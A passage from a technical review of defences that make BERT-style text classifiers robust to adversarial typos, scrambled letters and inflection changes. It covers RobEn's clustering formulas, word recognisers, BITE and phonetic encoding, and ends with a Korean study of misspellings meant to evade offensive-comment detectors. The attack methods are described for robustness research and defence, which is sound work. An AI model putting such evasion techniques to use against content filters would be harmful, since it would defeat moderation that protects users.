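The encoder gives a string outside the vocabulary the code of the most frequent vocabulary word that could have produced it through a typo. For example, "aut" could be a typo of "at" or "aunt", and it gets the code of "at" because "at" is more common. This rule favours common words. All the typos that "at" and "aunt" share get the code of "at", so some typos of "aunt" get a different code from "aunt" itself. Strings that no vocabulary word could have produced share a single code for unknown words. For BERT, this code is the symbol that marked hidden words during its original training.

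As in SEM, the code of a cluster is its most frequent word. A classifier trained from scratch could work with arbitrary symbols, but BERT was pretrained on ordinary English and does better with input that resembles it.

### Stability and fidelity as formulas

Words in the same cluster share a code. Larger clusters absorb more typos, which improves stability, but preserve less of the text, which reduces fidelity. RobEn scores a clustering C on both properties to find a compromise.

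Let ρ(w) be the frequency of word w as a share of all the words in ordinary text. The codes that an attacker can produce from w are

B_π(w) = { π(w′) : w′ ∈ B(w) }

and the stability of the clustering is

Stab(C) = − Σᵢ ρ(wᵢ) |B_π(wᵢ)|

This score is the negative of the average number of codes that an attacker can reach by making typos in a word of running text. The best possible score is −1, when no typo changes the code of any vocabulary word.

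Fidelity is harder to define because tasks need different information. Jones and colleagues give the example of encoding whole numbers. If the task is to tell odd numbers from even ones, 2 and 6 can share a code. If the task is to find the remainder after division by 3, they cannot. The encoder has to serve tasks that its developer does not know in advance, so the formula penalises every merger of words, whatever they mean. Each word wᵢ has a vector vᵢ with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. A cluster Cⱼ has the average of its members' vectors, weighted by frequency:

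μⱼ = Σ ρ(wᵢ) vᵢ / Σ ρ(wᵢ), with both sums over the words in Cⱼ

Fid(C) = − Σᵢ ρ(wᵢ) ‖vᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²

where c(i) is the number of the cluster that contains wᵢ. The best value is 0, when every word has its own code. The weighting imitates what happens in training. If "at" and "abet" share a code, nearly every occurrence of that code in the training texts was originally "at", so the classifier learns to treat it as "at". Sentences with "at" lose almost nothing, while the few sentences with "abet" lose more.

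Merging two words with frequencies a and b reduces fidelity by 2ab/(a + b), which depends only on how common the words are. Merging two synonyms therefore reduces fidelity as much as merging two antonyms of the same frequencies, although merging the antonyms would harm a film-review classifier far more. Replacing the vᵢ with word vectors would distinguish the two cases, but Jones and colleagues preferred to avoid the extra assumptions.

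The final objective is a weighted sum, with γ between 0 and 1:

Φ(C) = γ Fid(C) + (1 − γ) Stab(C)

Higher values are better. At γ = 0 only stability counts, and at γ = 1 only fidelity.

### Two ways to form the clusters

The simpler construction optimizes only for stability. It puts two words in the same cluster whenever a path of lines in the graph connects them, however long the path, so the clusters are the graph's connected components. Any two words that share a typo then share a code, and Stab reaches its maximum of −1. The drawback, as with SEM's merged chains, is that words at opposite ends of a long path also share a code.

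The other construction, agglomerative clustering, weighs both objectives:

1. Put each word in a cluster of its own.
2. For every pair of clusters joined by at least one line in the graph, compute what Φ would be if they merged.
3. Carry out the merger that raises Φ the most, and make the most frequent word of the merged cluster its code.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no merger raises Φ.

This procedure is greedy, so it may miss the best clustering overall. Jones and colleagues set γ = 0.3, the value that gave the highest robust accuracy on held-out film reviews.

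The two constructions differ on a vocabulary of three words: "at" (frequency 0.50), "about" (0.45) and "abet" (0.05). "Abet" shares the typo "aet" with "at" and the typo "abot" with "about", but "at" and "about" share none. The connected-component method puts all three words in one cluster because "abet" links the other two.

Agglomerative clustering starts with each of the three words in its own cluster. The encoding maps "aet" to "at" and "abot" to "about", the more frequent candidates. An attacker can therefore reach only one code from "at" and one from "about", but three from "abet", including its own. Stability is −(0.50 + 0.45 + 3 × 0.05) = −1.10.

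| Clusters | Stab | Fid | Φ at γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at; about; abet | −1.10 | 0 | −0.770 |
| at; about and abet | −1.05 | −0.090 | −0.762 |
| at, about and abet | −1.00 | −0.545 | −0.864 |

Merging "abet" with "about" removes one of the three codes, which raises stability by 0.05, but it lowers fidelity by 2 × 0.45 × 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.09. With the weights, Φ changes by 0.7 × 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.09 = +0.008, so the algorithm accepts the merger. (Merging "abet" with "at" would have raised Φ by very slightly less.) Adding "at" to the cluster would raise stability by another 0.05 but lower fidelity by 0.455, because the classifier could no longer distinguish two very common words. Φ would change by −0.1015, so the algorithm stops. An attacker can still change the code of "abet" to that of "at" by turning it into "aet", but "abet" makes up only one word in twenty, and typos in the other two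 words have no effect.

In this example, any γ between about 0.10 and 0.36 gives the same clusters. A smaller γ would merge all three words, and a larger one would leave them all separate.

Setting γ = 0.3 does not always keep common words apart. Suppose two words share a typo with each other and with no other word, and have frequencies a and b, where b is the smaller. Merging them raises stability by at least b and lowers fidelity by less than 2b, so Φ rises by more than 0.7b − 0.6b = 0.1b. The algorithm therefore always merges such a pair, however common both words are. "At" and "about" stay separate because the only word that links them is rare.

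Encoding can change real sentences drastically. *FiRo* (Nguyen and Chen, 2023) encodes a news sentence about Alex Trebek, host of the quiz show Jeopardy!, recovering from a minor heart attack in Los Angeles. In the encoded version, "alex think", the "heart of jeopardy", is recovering from a "mother heart attack" in "less angeles". "Host" and "heart" share no typo under the one-edit rule, so other words must connect them. A chain such as "host", "hot", "heat" and "heart" would be enough. Agglomerative clustering breaks some of these chains but leaves others intact.

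Φ should be maximised, because both its parts are penalties with a minus sign. The main text accordingly describes merging clusters for as long as Φ increases. But Jones and colleagues also mistakenly describe minimising Φ, in the main text and in an appendix, and their pseudocode accepts a merger only if it lowers Φ. A program that followed the pseudocode literally would merge nothing in the example above.

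The full procedure is slow for a large vocabulary because its running time grows in proportion to N²M, where N is the number of words and M is the number of lines in the graph. The code that Jones and colleagues released finds the connected components first, then runs the agglomerative step inside them in parallel. This does not change the result, because the algorithm never merges clusters from different components.

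### Exact robust accuracy

Since RobEn encodes each word separately, the encodings that an attacker can reach from a text are all the combinations of the codes reachable from its words:

{ E(x′) : x′ ∈ B(x) } = B_π(x₁) × … × B_π(x_L)

The sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants. The encoder can find all the reachable codes by processing each form of each word only once, which takes 78 + 182 + 78 + 390 = 728 lookups. If "was" and "miserable" could each reach two codes and the other two words only one, the variants would produce just four encodings, and four runs of the classifier g would give the exact answer.

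The method works only if these products stay small, and in practice they do. With the agglomerative clusters, Jones and colleagues found that most texts had fewer than nine reachable encodings, both in SST-2, a set of short film reviews, and in RTE, a set of sentence pairs. For 66% of the texts in SST-2 and 25% in RTE, all variants shared a single encoding. They did not test the 0.009% of test texts that had more than 10,000 encodings, and assumed that the attack succeeds on them. The reported robust accuracies could therefore be too low by at most about 0.01 percentage points.

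Other methods have to accept a smaller perturbation set or a weaker result. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) also computes an exact figure, called exhaustive accuracy, by running the classifier on every altered text, but this works only when B(x) is small enough to list. For synonym swaps in full-length reviews, Jia and colleagues could compute only an upper bound on the worst error. *CERT-ED* (2024) certifies a classifier against a limited number of edits by drawing random samples, 1,000 for the prediction and 4,000 for the size of the protected region, and the certificate holds with 95% confidence. RobEn needs neither sampling nor a loose bound, but it depends on an encoder with few outputs.

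Enumeration also gives exact robust accuracy against weaker attackers. Jones and colleagues calculated it for an attacker who may alter at most b words, for different values of b. On every dataset it reached its lowest level at b = 4, so an attacker who can alter every word in a text breaks no more texts than one limited to four. Most words have only one reachable code, so altering them doesn't change their encoding.

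### Results on six tasks

Jones and colleagues tested RobEn on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English classification tasks. The classifier had to decide whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether two sentences (MRPC) or two questions (QQP) have the same meaning, whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and RTE), and whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI). Jones and colleagues used the same clusters for all six tasks, with BERT as the classifier.

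The RobEn paper compares its method with two other defences, data augmentation and a typo corrector. The first trains BERT on the original training texts plus four randomly misspelled copies of each. The second uses the word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues to correct typos.

Neither defence leaves a short list of encodings to check, so Jones and colleagues attacked them with a beam search, which altered one word at a time and kept the five most damaging versions. To save time, the search tried only four random typos for each short word and only single-letter deletions for each long one. For "miserable", it tried seven of the 389 possible misspellings. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Rows marked "attacked" show accuracy under the beam search, and rows marked "robust" give exact values.

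| System | Measure | SST-2 | MRPC | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, undefended | standard | 93.8 | 87.7 | 91.3 | 84.6 | 88.6 | 71.1 | 86.2 |
| BERT, undefended | attacked | 8.7 | 10.0 | 17.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| Data augmentation | standard | 92.2 | 84.3 | 88.7 | 83.0 | 87.4 | 63.5 | 83.1 |
| Data augmentation | attacked | 17.1 | 1.0 | 27.6 | 15.4 | 10.7 | 1.4 | 12.2 |
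| Typo corrector | standard | 89.6 | 80.9 | 87.6 | 75.9 | 80.5 | 54.9 | 78.2 |
| Typo corrector | attacked | 53.2 | 30.1 | 52.0 | 23.0 | 32.3 | 21.3 | 35.3 |
| RobEn, connected components | standard | 80.6 | 79.9 | 84.2 | 65.7 | 73.3 | 52.7 | 72.7 |
| RobEn, connected components | robust | 80.1 | 79.4 | 82.2 | 61.4 | 70.5 | 46.6 | 70.0 |
| RobEn, agglomerative | standard | 83.1 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 76.6 | 59.2 | 76.1 |
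| RobEn, agglomerative | robust | 80.7 | 80.9 | 81.4 | 62.8 | 71.9 | 49.8 | 71.3 |

With agglomerative clusters, RobEn correctly classified every permitted variant of 71.3% of the texts. Under a beam search, which tried only a tiny fraction of the variants, RobEn's accuracy was 73.4% and the typo corrector's was 35.3%. The corrector's accuracy across all variants is unknown but can't exceed 35.3%, so RobEn's advantage is at least 36 points on either measure. Data augmentation barely helped, and on MRPC it left BERT less accurate under attack than it was with no defence.

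The typo corrector was at a disadvantage because its vocabulary had only 10,000 words, including the unknown-word symbol, against RobEn's 100,000. Jones and colleagues replaced every word it failed to recognise with "a". Both choices followed the corrector's original design, so this is a fair test of the published system. A larger vocabulary might preserve more of the text, but it would also give the corrector more words to confuse with one another.

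RobEn also did well on attacks that earlier defences were built for. Pruthi and colleagues reported 75.0% accuracy on SST-2 when an attacker could make one typo per review. RobEn's accuracy on the same dataset was 80.7% when the attacker could make a typo in every word. Huang and colleagues had used interval bound propagation to guarantee 74.9% accuracy on SST-2 against up to three replaced letters. RobEn's advantage over that result is partly due to the classifier, because their method worked only with a small convolutional network and RobEn could use BERT. But being able to choose the classifier is one of the benefits of putting the defence in an encoder.

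### The cost on unaltered text

RobEn lowered average accuracy on texts without typos from 86.2% to 76.1%, a much larger loss than SEM's 0.5 to 2.8 points on its own datasets. But the typo corrector lost nearly as much, and on MRPC and RTE it was less accurate than RobEn even before any attack.

The loss varies widely by task. It was 3.9 points on MRPC and 6.3 on QQP, but 15.5 on MNLI. Whether one sentence follows from another can depend on a single word, whereas a film review usually contains several clues. On RTE, agglomerative RobEn had a robust accuracy of 49.8%. Its guarantee is of no use on this task, because a program that always gave the more common of the two possible answers would be right at least half the time, and no typo could change its output.

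The perturbation set is partly to blame, because it allows edits that change the correct label. Nguyen and Chen give an example in which one sentence says Tom testifies against John and another says Tom refuses to turn on his friend. The sentences contradict each other, but if an attacker changes the second "Tom" to "Tim", they arguably no longer do. RobEn's rules permit this edit, and robust accuracy is still scored against the original label, so a classifier that notices the change is marked wrong. An encoder can prevent this only by giving Tom and Tim the same code, but then the classifier can't solve any text that depends on telling them apart. Nguyen and Chen warn that such label changes become more likely as the attacker alters more words.

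Agglomerative clustering recovered part of the lost accuracy. It raised average standard accuracy by 3.4 points over connected components and robust accuracy by 1.3 points, even though more typos can now change the encoding. These figures give the share of test texts, in per cent, for which all permitted variants have the same encoding:

| Clusters | SST-2 | MRPC | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
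|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected components | 86.9 | 71.6 | 72.7 | 45.3 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 61.9 |
| Agglomerative | 65.6 | 50.0 | 62.7 | 35.4 | 36.6 | 25.2 | 45.9 |

The figures for connected components are below 100% because of words outside the vocabulary. Such a word has no cluster, so one of its typos may be encoded as a typo of some vocabulary word while another gets the code for unknown words.

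A classifier can give a text the same label even when typos change its encoding. With agglomerative clusters, three quarters of the texts in RTE had more than one encoding, yet robust accuracy was only 9.4 points below standard accuracy. On SST-2 the gap was 2.4 points. Allowing some instability can therefore improve robust accuracy. When Jones and colleagues increased γ from 0 to 1 on SST-2, standard accuracy rose steadily, but so did the gap, so robust accuracy rose at first and then fell.

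### Scrambled letters

Jones and colleagues also let the attacker rearrange the inner letters of every word in any order, so that "perturbation" might become "peabreuottin". A beam search using these scrambles reduced undefended BERT's average accuracy from 86.2% to 15.7%. RobEn with connected components had a robust accuracy of 81.4%, the same as its standard accuracy.

The match is exact because scrambling never changes the first letter, the last letter or the collection of letters in between. The encoder can sort the inner letters and use the resulting string to identify the cluster. All scrambles of a word then get the same code, even if the word is outside the vocabulary. A scramble of a scramble is also a scramble of the original word, so a cluster contains only words that the attacker could exchange for one another.

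Standard accuracy was 4.8 points lower with the encoding than without a defence. It fell only from 93.8% to 93.2% on SST-2, but from 71.1% to 61.4% on RTE. Merged words probably explain little of this loss, because few pairs of English words are scrambles of each other, as "trial" and "trail" are. A more likely cause is the treatment of words outside the vocabulary. RTE draws on sources where names matter, and when the encoder replaces a name with the unknown-word symbol, the model can no longer use that name to match one sentence with the other.

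### What "reusable" means

Jones and colleagues present RobEn as a defence that a developer builds once and uses for many tasks. This is true of the clusters, which come from word frequencies and spelling. The only labelled data that influenced them were the film reviews used to choose γ. But BERT still had to train on encoded text for each task, and Nguyen and Chen point out that a classifier trained on ordinary text would not work on RobEn's output. Developers therefore cannot add the encoder to a finished system without retraining its classifier.

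The clusters also depend on the attack. To defend against a different kind of typo, a developer has to define a new B(x), draw a new graph and build new clusters, as Jones and colleagues did for scrambled letters. They expect the framework to extend easily to synonyms. Inserted sentences and rearranged syntax would be harder to defend against, since no word-by-word table can undo them.

### Later tests and extensions

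In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the agglomerative version of RobEn for SST-2 and obtained a standard accuracy of 83.9%, close to the original 83.1%. Their attack succeeded on 0.96% of texts when restricted to the kinds of typo the encoder assumes, and on up to 100% without that restriction. The guarantee therefore holds for the set B(x) on which the clusters are based, but gives no protection outside it.

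Jones and colleagues had suggested using context in future work, and Nguyen and Chen did so in FiRo. Their encoder represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an average of the letters between, then adds the same information from the two neighbouring words. For each input word, it outputs the best fit among the vocabulary words within one edit, of which there are fewer than 100. FiRo uses the same 100,000-word vocabulary as RobEn, but it can keep "host" where the context supports it, while RobEn encodes "host" as "heart" in every sentence.

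Nguyen and Chen compared the encoders on the same six GLUE tasks, with up to seven altered words per text. RobEn was the most robust of the defences they tested and had the lowest fidelity, which they measured as the share of output words that match the clean text. This measure is stricter than the formula used to build RobEn's clusters. If an encoder replaces "host" with "heart", the word counts as a complete loss, although a classifier trained on encoded text can partly learn what "heart" stands for. BERT with FiRo was generally more accurate than BERT with RobEn, a typo corrector or adversarial training.

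FiRo's use of context makes exact robust accuracy much harder to compute. In "the movie was miserable", RobEn's code for "movie" depends only on that word, which has 182 possible forms. FiRo's output at the same position depends on three words, which together have about 1.1 million combinations of forms (78 × 182 × 78). Nguyen and Chen report accuracy under attacks, so their results and RobEn's guaranteed figures measure different things.

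Little work has built directly on this approach since. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, found that few new methods against misspellings had appeared since the arrival of large language models, and suggested that the high cost of experiments was the likely reason. *CluCERT* (2025) uses clustering to certify large language models, but against synonym swaps rather than typos. It filters altered versions of a text to keep those with a consistent meaning, and it obtains its guarantee from random sampling instead of a fixed table of codes.

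Larger models have reduced the problem RobEn addresses but have not removed it. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found that larger models kept more of their accuracy as typos accumulated but still lost some. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on requests to a digital assistant and found that typos lowered accuracy more than missing punctuation, lower-case text or swapped words did. The model with the highest accuracy on clean requests, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, lost almost nine times as much accuracy to typos as the newer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that errors in the individual letters of Korean syllables also lowered the accuracy of two much larger models, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite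 and Qwen3-235B. All three experiments used random typos, which are milder than the worst case RobEn guards against.

RobEn's own results all come from BERT models fine-tuned on encoded text for each task. People often prompt large language models without training them further. Such a model would have to interpret "the heart of jeopardy" without having been trained on the encoder's output.

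## Encoders that recognise words or separate their endings

A word recogniser, unlike RobEn, outputs ordinary English, which a classifier can read without being trained on the recogniser's output. Pruthi and colleagues trained their recogniser separately from their classifiers, and one recogniser can preprocess text for several classifiers.

### Reading words without the order of their inner letters

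People can read "Cmabrigde" almost as easily as "Cambridge". Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016), in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*, built a network with the same tolerance. It receives each word as three lists of numbers joined end to end:

x = [first; inner; last]

Each list has one position for every character in the alphabet. The first list has a 1 at the word's first letter, the last list has a 1 at its last letter, and the inner list counts the letters in between. For "University", the first list marks U and the last marks y. The inner list has a 2 for i and a 1 each for e, n, r, s, t and v. "Uinervtisy" produces the same numbers.

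An LSTM reads these vectors word by word and gives a probability to every word in a fixed vocabulary. To train it, a program corrupts ordinary text and the network learns to restore the original. Training minimises the cross-entropy

L = − Σₙ log P(wₙ | s′)

where wₙ is the n-th original word and s′ is the corrupted text. The loss is small when the network gives the original words high probabilities. Since the program knows which words it corrupted, nobody has to label anything.

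On newspaper text, the network restored 99.0% of words with scrambled inner letters, 96.7% of words with an inserted letter and 85.7% of words with a missing letter. Enchant, a widely used spelling checker, restored 57.2%, 88.5% and 37.0%. Missing letters are the hardest case because deleting a letter removes information. "Place" without its l is "pace", and "mss" could be "mess", "mass" or "miss", so only the surrounding words can show which word was meant.

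These accuracies cover only words in the network's vocabulary of 10,000. Pruthi and colleagues point out that a recogniser could score 100% on this kind of test by learning a handful of words and ignoring the rest. An attacker is free to target the rest. They kept the three-part input but used a bidirectional LSTM, so that the words on both sides of a typo help to identify it. They also added a rule for words that the network marks as unknown, and compared three versions of it:

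- **Pass through:** leave the word as it is, typo included.
- **Neutral word:** replace it with "a", which is about equally common in every class.
- **Background model:** hand it to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary.

The main recogniser was trained on 8,544 short film reviews, and the background model on 54,000 longer ones with a vocabulary of 78,470 words. In a test with a typo in nearly every longer word, falling back on the background model gave the lowest word error rate, at 6.9%. Passing unrecognised words through unchanged gave 10.2%, and replacing them with the neutral word gave 10.6%. About half of the errors with the neutral word were unavoidable, because 5.25% of the test words never occurred in the smaller set of reviews. Used on its own, the background model had an error rate of 8.7%, worse than when it served as a fallback, because it has more words to confuse and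 its word frequencies come from a different kind of text.

### Sensitivity, and why the more accurate recogniser defends less well

An attacker needs only one output that misleads the classifier, so the variety of a recogniser's mistakes matters as well as their number. Pruthi and colleagues measure this variety as sensitivity. Let s′₁, …, s′ₙ be the altered versions of a sentence s, W the recogniser, and V the step that turns its output into the classifier's tokens. Then

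sensitivity = average over s of #ᵤ( V(W(s′₁)), …, V(W(s′ₙ)) ) / n

where #ᵤ counts the distinct items in the list. The lowest possible value is 1/n, when all the altered versions give the classifier the same input. Stability in RobEn rests on the same kind of count, without the division by n.

Suppose an attacker tries ten misspellings of "beautiful". The recogniser restores seven and marks three as unknown. A background model might turn those three into "beautiful", "bountiful" and "boastful".

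| Fallback | Wrong words | Distinct inputs to BERT | Distinct inputs to a word-level model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass through | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Neutral word | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Background model | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The background model makes the fewest errors here, but it lets the attacker put "boastful" into the review. With the neutral word, the attacker can only delete "beautiful". Passing the three misspellings through is as safe as using the neutral word for a word-level model, which treats all unknown strings alike, but it is less safe for BERT.

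The measured values follow the same order. The table gives percentages for film reviews, with BERT as the classifier. The attacker could make one or two edits per review, each of which could swap two letters, drop a letter, insert one or replace one with a neighbouring key. The one-edit figures are exact because the search tried every permitted typo. For two edits the search was greedy, so the true accuracies may be lower than those shown.

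| Defence | Word error rate | Sensitivity | Standard accuracy | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Adversarial training | – | – | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Spelling checker (After the Deadline) | 11.2 | – | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, pass through | 10.2 | 30.3 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, background model | 6.9 | 14.7 | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
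| Recogniser, neutral word | 10.6 | 11.3 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The neutral word defends BERT best, although it makes 50% more errors than the background model. The margin is small. The accuracies of the four defended systems with one or two edits are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests samples of 200 reviews. If so, a difference of two points is only four reviews. The finding is more convincing because Pruthi and colleagues also tested three LSTM networks, which read words, characters or both, and the neutral word beat the background model on each of them with both one and two edits. On the word-level network, the background model barely helped. Accuracy with one edit was 59.6%, compared with 58.6% for no defence and 63.2% for either of the other fallbacks.

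Sensitivity can only be compared between recognisers facing the same kind of typo. With the neutral word, sensitivity was 17.5% for swapped letters and 0.8% for inserted ones, yet insertions did more damage. "Beautiful" allows six swaps of neighbouring inner letters but up to 208 insertions, so its lowest possible sensitivities are about 17% and 0.5%. An attacker who inserts letters has more distinct outputs to choose from, even though those outputs make up a smaller share of the attempts.

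The recogniser is fully invariant to swaps. Exchanging two inner letters doesn't change its three-part input, so it returns the same output and E(x′) = E(x). BERT with the neutral word scored 88.3% on unaltered reviews and the same after one or two swaps. The pass-through version loses this guarantee because it leaves the letters of unknown words in the attacker's order. Its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 85.5% with one swap.

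Replacing unknown words with a neutral word does more harm where names matter. On 200 sentence pairs from MRPC, where BERT has to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, this method replaced correctly spelled names with "a" and lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89.0% to 84.0%. Passing unknown words through unchanged did not lower that accuracy, and it was also better against one edit, at 84.5% compared with 82.5%. With two edits, the neutral word was better by one point, while undefended BERT fell to 31.0%.

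All these attackers could edit only one or two words. The same recogniser was much less robust in tests by Jones and colleagues, where every word could contain a typo. Its use of context may have contributed, since the neighbouring words it uses to identify an unclear word would also be misspelled.

### Separating the base form from the ending

Many people write "he take the bus yesterday" without any wish to mislead a classifier. Speakers of Colloquial Singapore English, African American Vernacular English and English as a second language often use endings that differ from the standard. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Inflections! Improving NLP for Non-Standard Englishes with Base-Inflection Encoding*, designed an encoder for such variation. Base-Inflection Encoding (BITE) processes a sentence in four steps:

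1. A tagger marks each word's part of speech and grammatical form.
2. For each noun, verb and adjective, a dictionary with some extra rules supplies the base form.
3. If the word has an inflected form, the encoder writes the base form followed by a symbol for the inflection. It copies all other words unchanged.
4. BERT's usual tokenizer splits the result into subwords.

"Took" becomes "take" plus a symbol for the past tense, and "taking" becomes "take" plus a symbol for the -ing form. BERT's own tokenizer gives "took" a single token that has nothing in common with its token for "take". It can also split related words inconsistently. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a tokenizer splits "danced" into "dance" and "d" but "dancing" into "danc" and "ing", so a model has to learn from data that "dance" and "danc" are the same verb.

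If an attacker changes "took" to "taking", BITE still gives the classifier "take", but the symbol after it changes. The two sentences have different encodings, so the proof that identical encodings give identical predictions doesn't apply. "Take", "takes", "took", "taken" and "taking" reach the classifier as five different inputs, as they would without an encoder. BITE rarely gives different sentences the same encoding, which is why a program can usually rebuild the original sentence from the encoded one. The exceptions involve words with two forms for the same function, such as "dreamed" and "dreamt".

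BITE therefore protects a classifier only through what the classifier learns. Every form of "take" helps train the same symbol, and the classifier can learn how much weight to give the endings for its task.

Tan and colleagues tested this on two tasks, using an attack that searches for the most damaging inflections. In MNLI, BERT decides whether one sentence follows from another. Part of the test set comes from the same kinds of text as the training data, and part from different kinds. In SQuAD 2.0, BERT finds the answer to a question in a passage or reports that there is none. The table gives accuracy for MNLI and F1 for SQuAD, each before and after the attack. F1 measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one.

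| System | MNLI, same sources | MNLI, other sources | SQuAD 2.0, all | SQuAD 2.0, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.4 → 58.7 | 83.6 → 59.8 | 72.8 → 59.3 | 74.6 → 61.4 |
| BERT with BITE | 83.0 → 76.1 | 83.5 → 76.6 | 72.7 → 69.2 | 74.5 → 71.3 |
| BERT, adversarial fine-tuning | 83.9 → 83.9 | 83.9 → 75.8 | 74.5 → 68.2 | 79.1 → 72.2 |
| BERT with BITE, one more pass | 82.2 → 81.1 | 83.4 → 81.0 | 73.7 → 70.7 | 75.5 → 72.6 |

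BITE recovered about 17 points on MNLI and 10 on SQuAD, and lost less than half a point on unaltered text. Compared with adversarial fine-tuning, its results are mixed. For fine-tuning, Tan and colleagues added four altered copies of each training text and trained the finished model for one more pass. They also gave BITE an extra pass, on unaltered text. Under attack, BITE scored higher on SQuAD, by 0.4 and 2.4 points, and on MNLI texts from sources not seen in training, by more than five. Fine-tuning scored almost three points higher on MNLI texts from sources seen in training, and it scored higher on unaltered text throughout. Part of its advantage on unaltered text may come from the larger training set, which gave the model several times as many updates in its extra pass.

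One accuracy figure for adversarial fine-tuning looks doubtful. On MNLI texts from the familiar sources, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 83.86% before the attack and 83.87% after it. On the other texts, the attack lowered its accuracy by eight points. Tan and colleagues take the difference to mean that adversarial fine-tuning transfers poorly to new kinds of text. That may be right, but a search for damaging changes should lower any model's accuracy at least a little, even on familiar texts.

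### What the ending symbol costs and contributes

To see how much the inflection symbols weaken the defence, Tan and colleagues replaced all of them with a single dummy symbol, so that "took" and "taking" have the same encoding. On MNLI texts from the familiar sources, accuracy under attack rose from 76.1% to 80.2%, while standard accuracy fell only from 83.0% to 82.3%. The dummy symbol also helped against the attack in English-to-German translation, but it lowered the translation score on unaltered text from 29.6 to 28.1, since translation depends on tense.

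Even with the dummy symbol, the attack still lowered the score by two points. Tan and colleagues suspect the tagger is responsible, because it relies on context and can fail when the endings are wrong. In the phrase "it could turns out even better", it labelled "turns" as a singular noun, so the encoder left the word whole instead of reducing it to "turn". Step 3 leaves another gap, because an uninflected word gets no symbol and changing "take" to "took" therefore adds one, even if it is only the dummy.

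Which part of a sentence changes seems to matter more than how much of it changes. Tan and colleagues compared the encodings of original and attacked sentences and found them only 1 to 2.5% more similar with BITE than without, although accuracy rose by 17 points. A plausible explanation is that BITE preserves the base forms, which carry most of the meaning.

BITE also helped on real dialect text by an indirect measure, pseudo-perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the actual words hidden from it. The texts were interviews with African Americans and posts from a Singaporean forum. On these, the pseudo-perplexity of BERT further trained on standard English with BITE was 50 to 65% of the value for BERT without BITE. Neither model had trained on either dialect. Lower pseudo-perplexity does not by itself mean more accurate classification.

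### Endings in newer models and other languages

Later work suggests that language models learn to separate endings for themselves, to some extent. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained small classifiers on the internal states of several models. Those trained on BERT's states identified past tenses with about 97% accuracy and plurals with about 99%. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) transformed the internal states of the 2023 language model Llama-2-7b, using attention heads that earlier research had found to copy a word's written form. Subtracting "code" from "coding" and adding "dance" then gave "dancing". However, an ending can still influence the label even when a model represents it separately. The inflection attack lowered BERT's MNLI score by 25 points, although BERT's states contain this grammatical information.

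Splitting off an ending works well for English but not for every language. Amharic interleaves the consonants of a root with a changing pattern. *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?* (2026) shows that no single unit in a substring vocabulary can spell such a root in two different forms. Its tokenizer outputs the root and the pattern separately, much as BITE outputs "take" and the tense. It also needs a fallback, and sends words without a known root to an ordinary subword tokenizer.

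*Morpheus* (2026), a tokenizer for Turkish, also divides words at grammatical boundaries, and its encoding is exactly reversible. Earlier Turkish tokenizers either followed the grammar or were reversible, and those that followed the grammar needed more tokens per word. Reversibility is useful for a model that has to write Turkish. But a reversible encoder never gives two texts the same encoding, so it cannot provide an encoding defence's strongest guarantee. *Beyond Subtokens* (2026) builds each word's vector from its characters instead of dividing the word, so the forms of a Latin noun can share what a model learns about their common stem.

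### Encoding by sound

Writers who want to avoid a filter often misspell words in ways that still sound right. This is easy in Korean, since readers can usually recover a word from its sound, and the letters in each syllable block have similar-sounding alternatives. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PHISH in MESH*, attacked detectors of offensive comments by swapping in these alternatives. As a defence, they ran each text through a phonemizer, which converts spelling into a sequence of speech sounds, and gave the detector this sequence alongside the text. They trained the detectors only on unaltered comments.

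The results use F1 again, but here it combines the share of flagged comments that are offensive with the share of offensive comments that the detector flags. When two letters were changed in 30% of the syllables that allow it, a Korean BERT model's score on one of two datasets fell from 75.1 to 56.6. With the sounds as an extra input, it fell from 79.5 to 70.9. The score of KCBERT, whose original training data included online comments, fell from 77.5 to 69.2 without the sounds and from 81.4 to 72.7 with them, so adding the sounds left it with a higher final score but a slightly larger drop. On the other dataset, BERT also lost more with the sounds than without, 9.3 points compared with 7.5.

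For these models, phonetic information seems to have improved detection in general more than it protected it against attack. Kim and colleagues take the gain on unaltered comments as evidence that real commenters already use phonetic spellings. But the version with these scores also adds an attention layer to every block, so some of the gain may come from the larger network. A second version, which replaces existing layers instead, improved BERT's score on unaltered comments by less than one point but raised its score under attack from 56.6 to 68.9.

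The sounds can't make the detector fully invariant, because it also receives the altered text. Even if it received only the sounds, some changes would still reach it. Korean speakers pronounce certain final consonants identically, so swapping those may not change the sounds. But the attack also swaps first consonants and vowels that are only similar, and the phonemizer writes these differently. The attack chose its substitutions at random, so one that searched for the most harmful substitutions would probably do more damage.

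### Encoding by appearance

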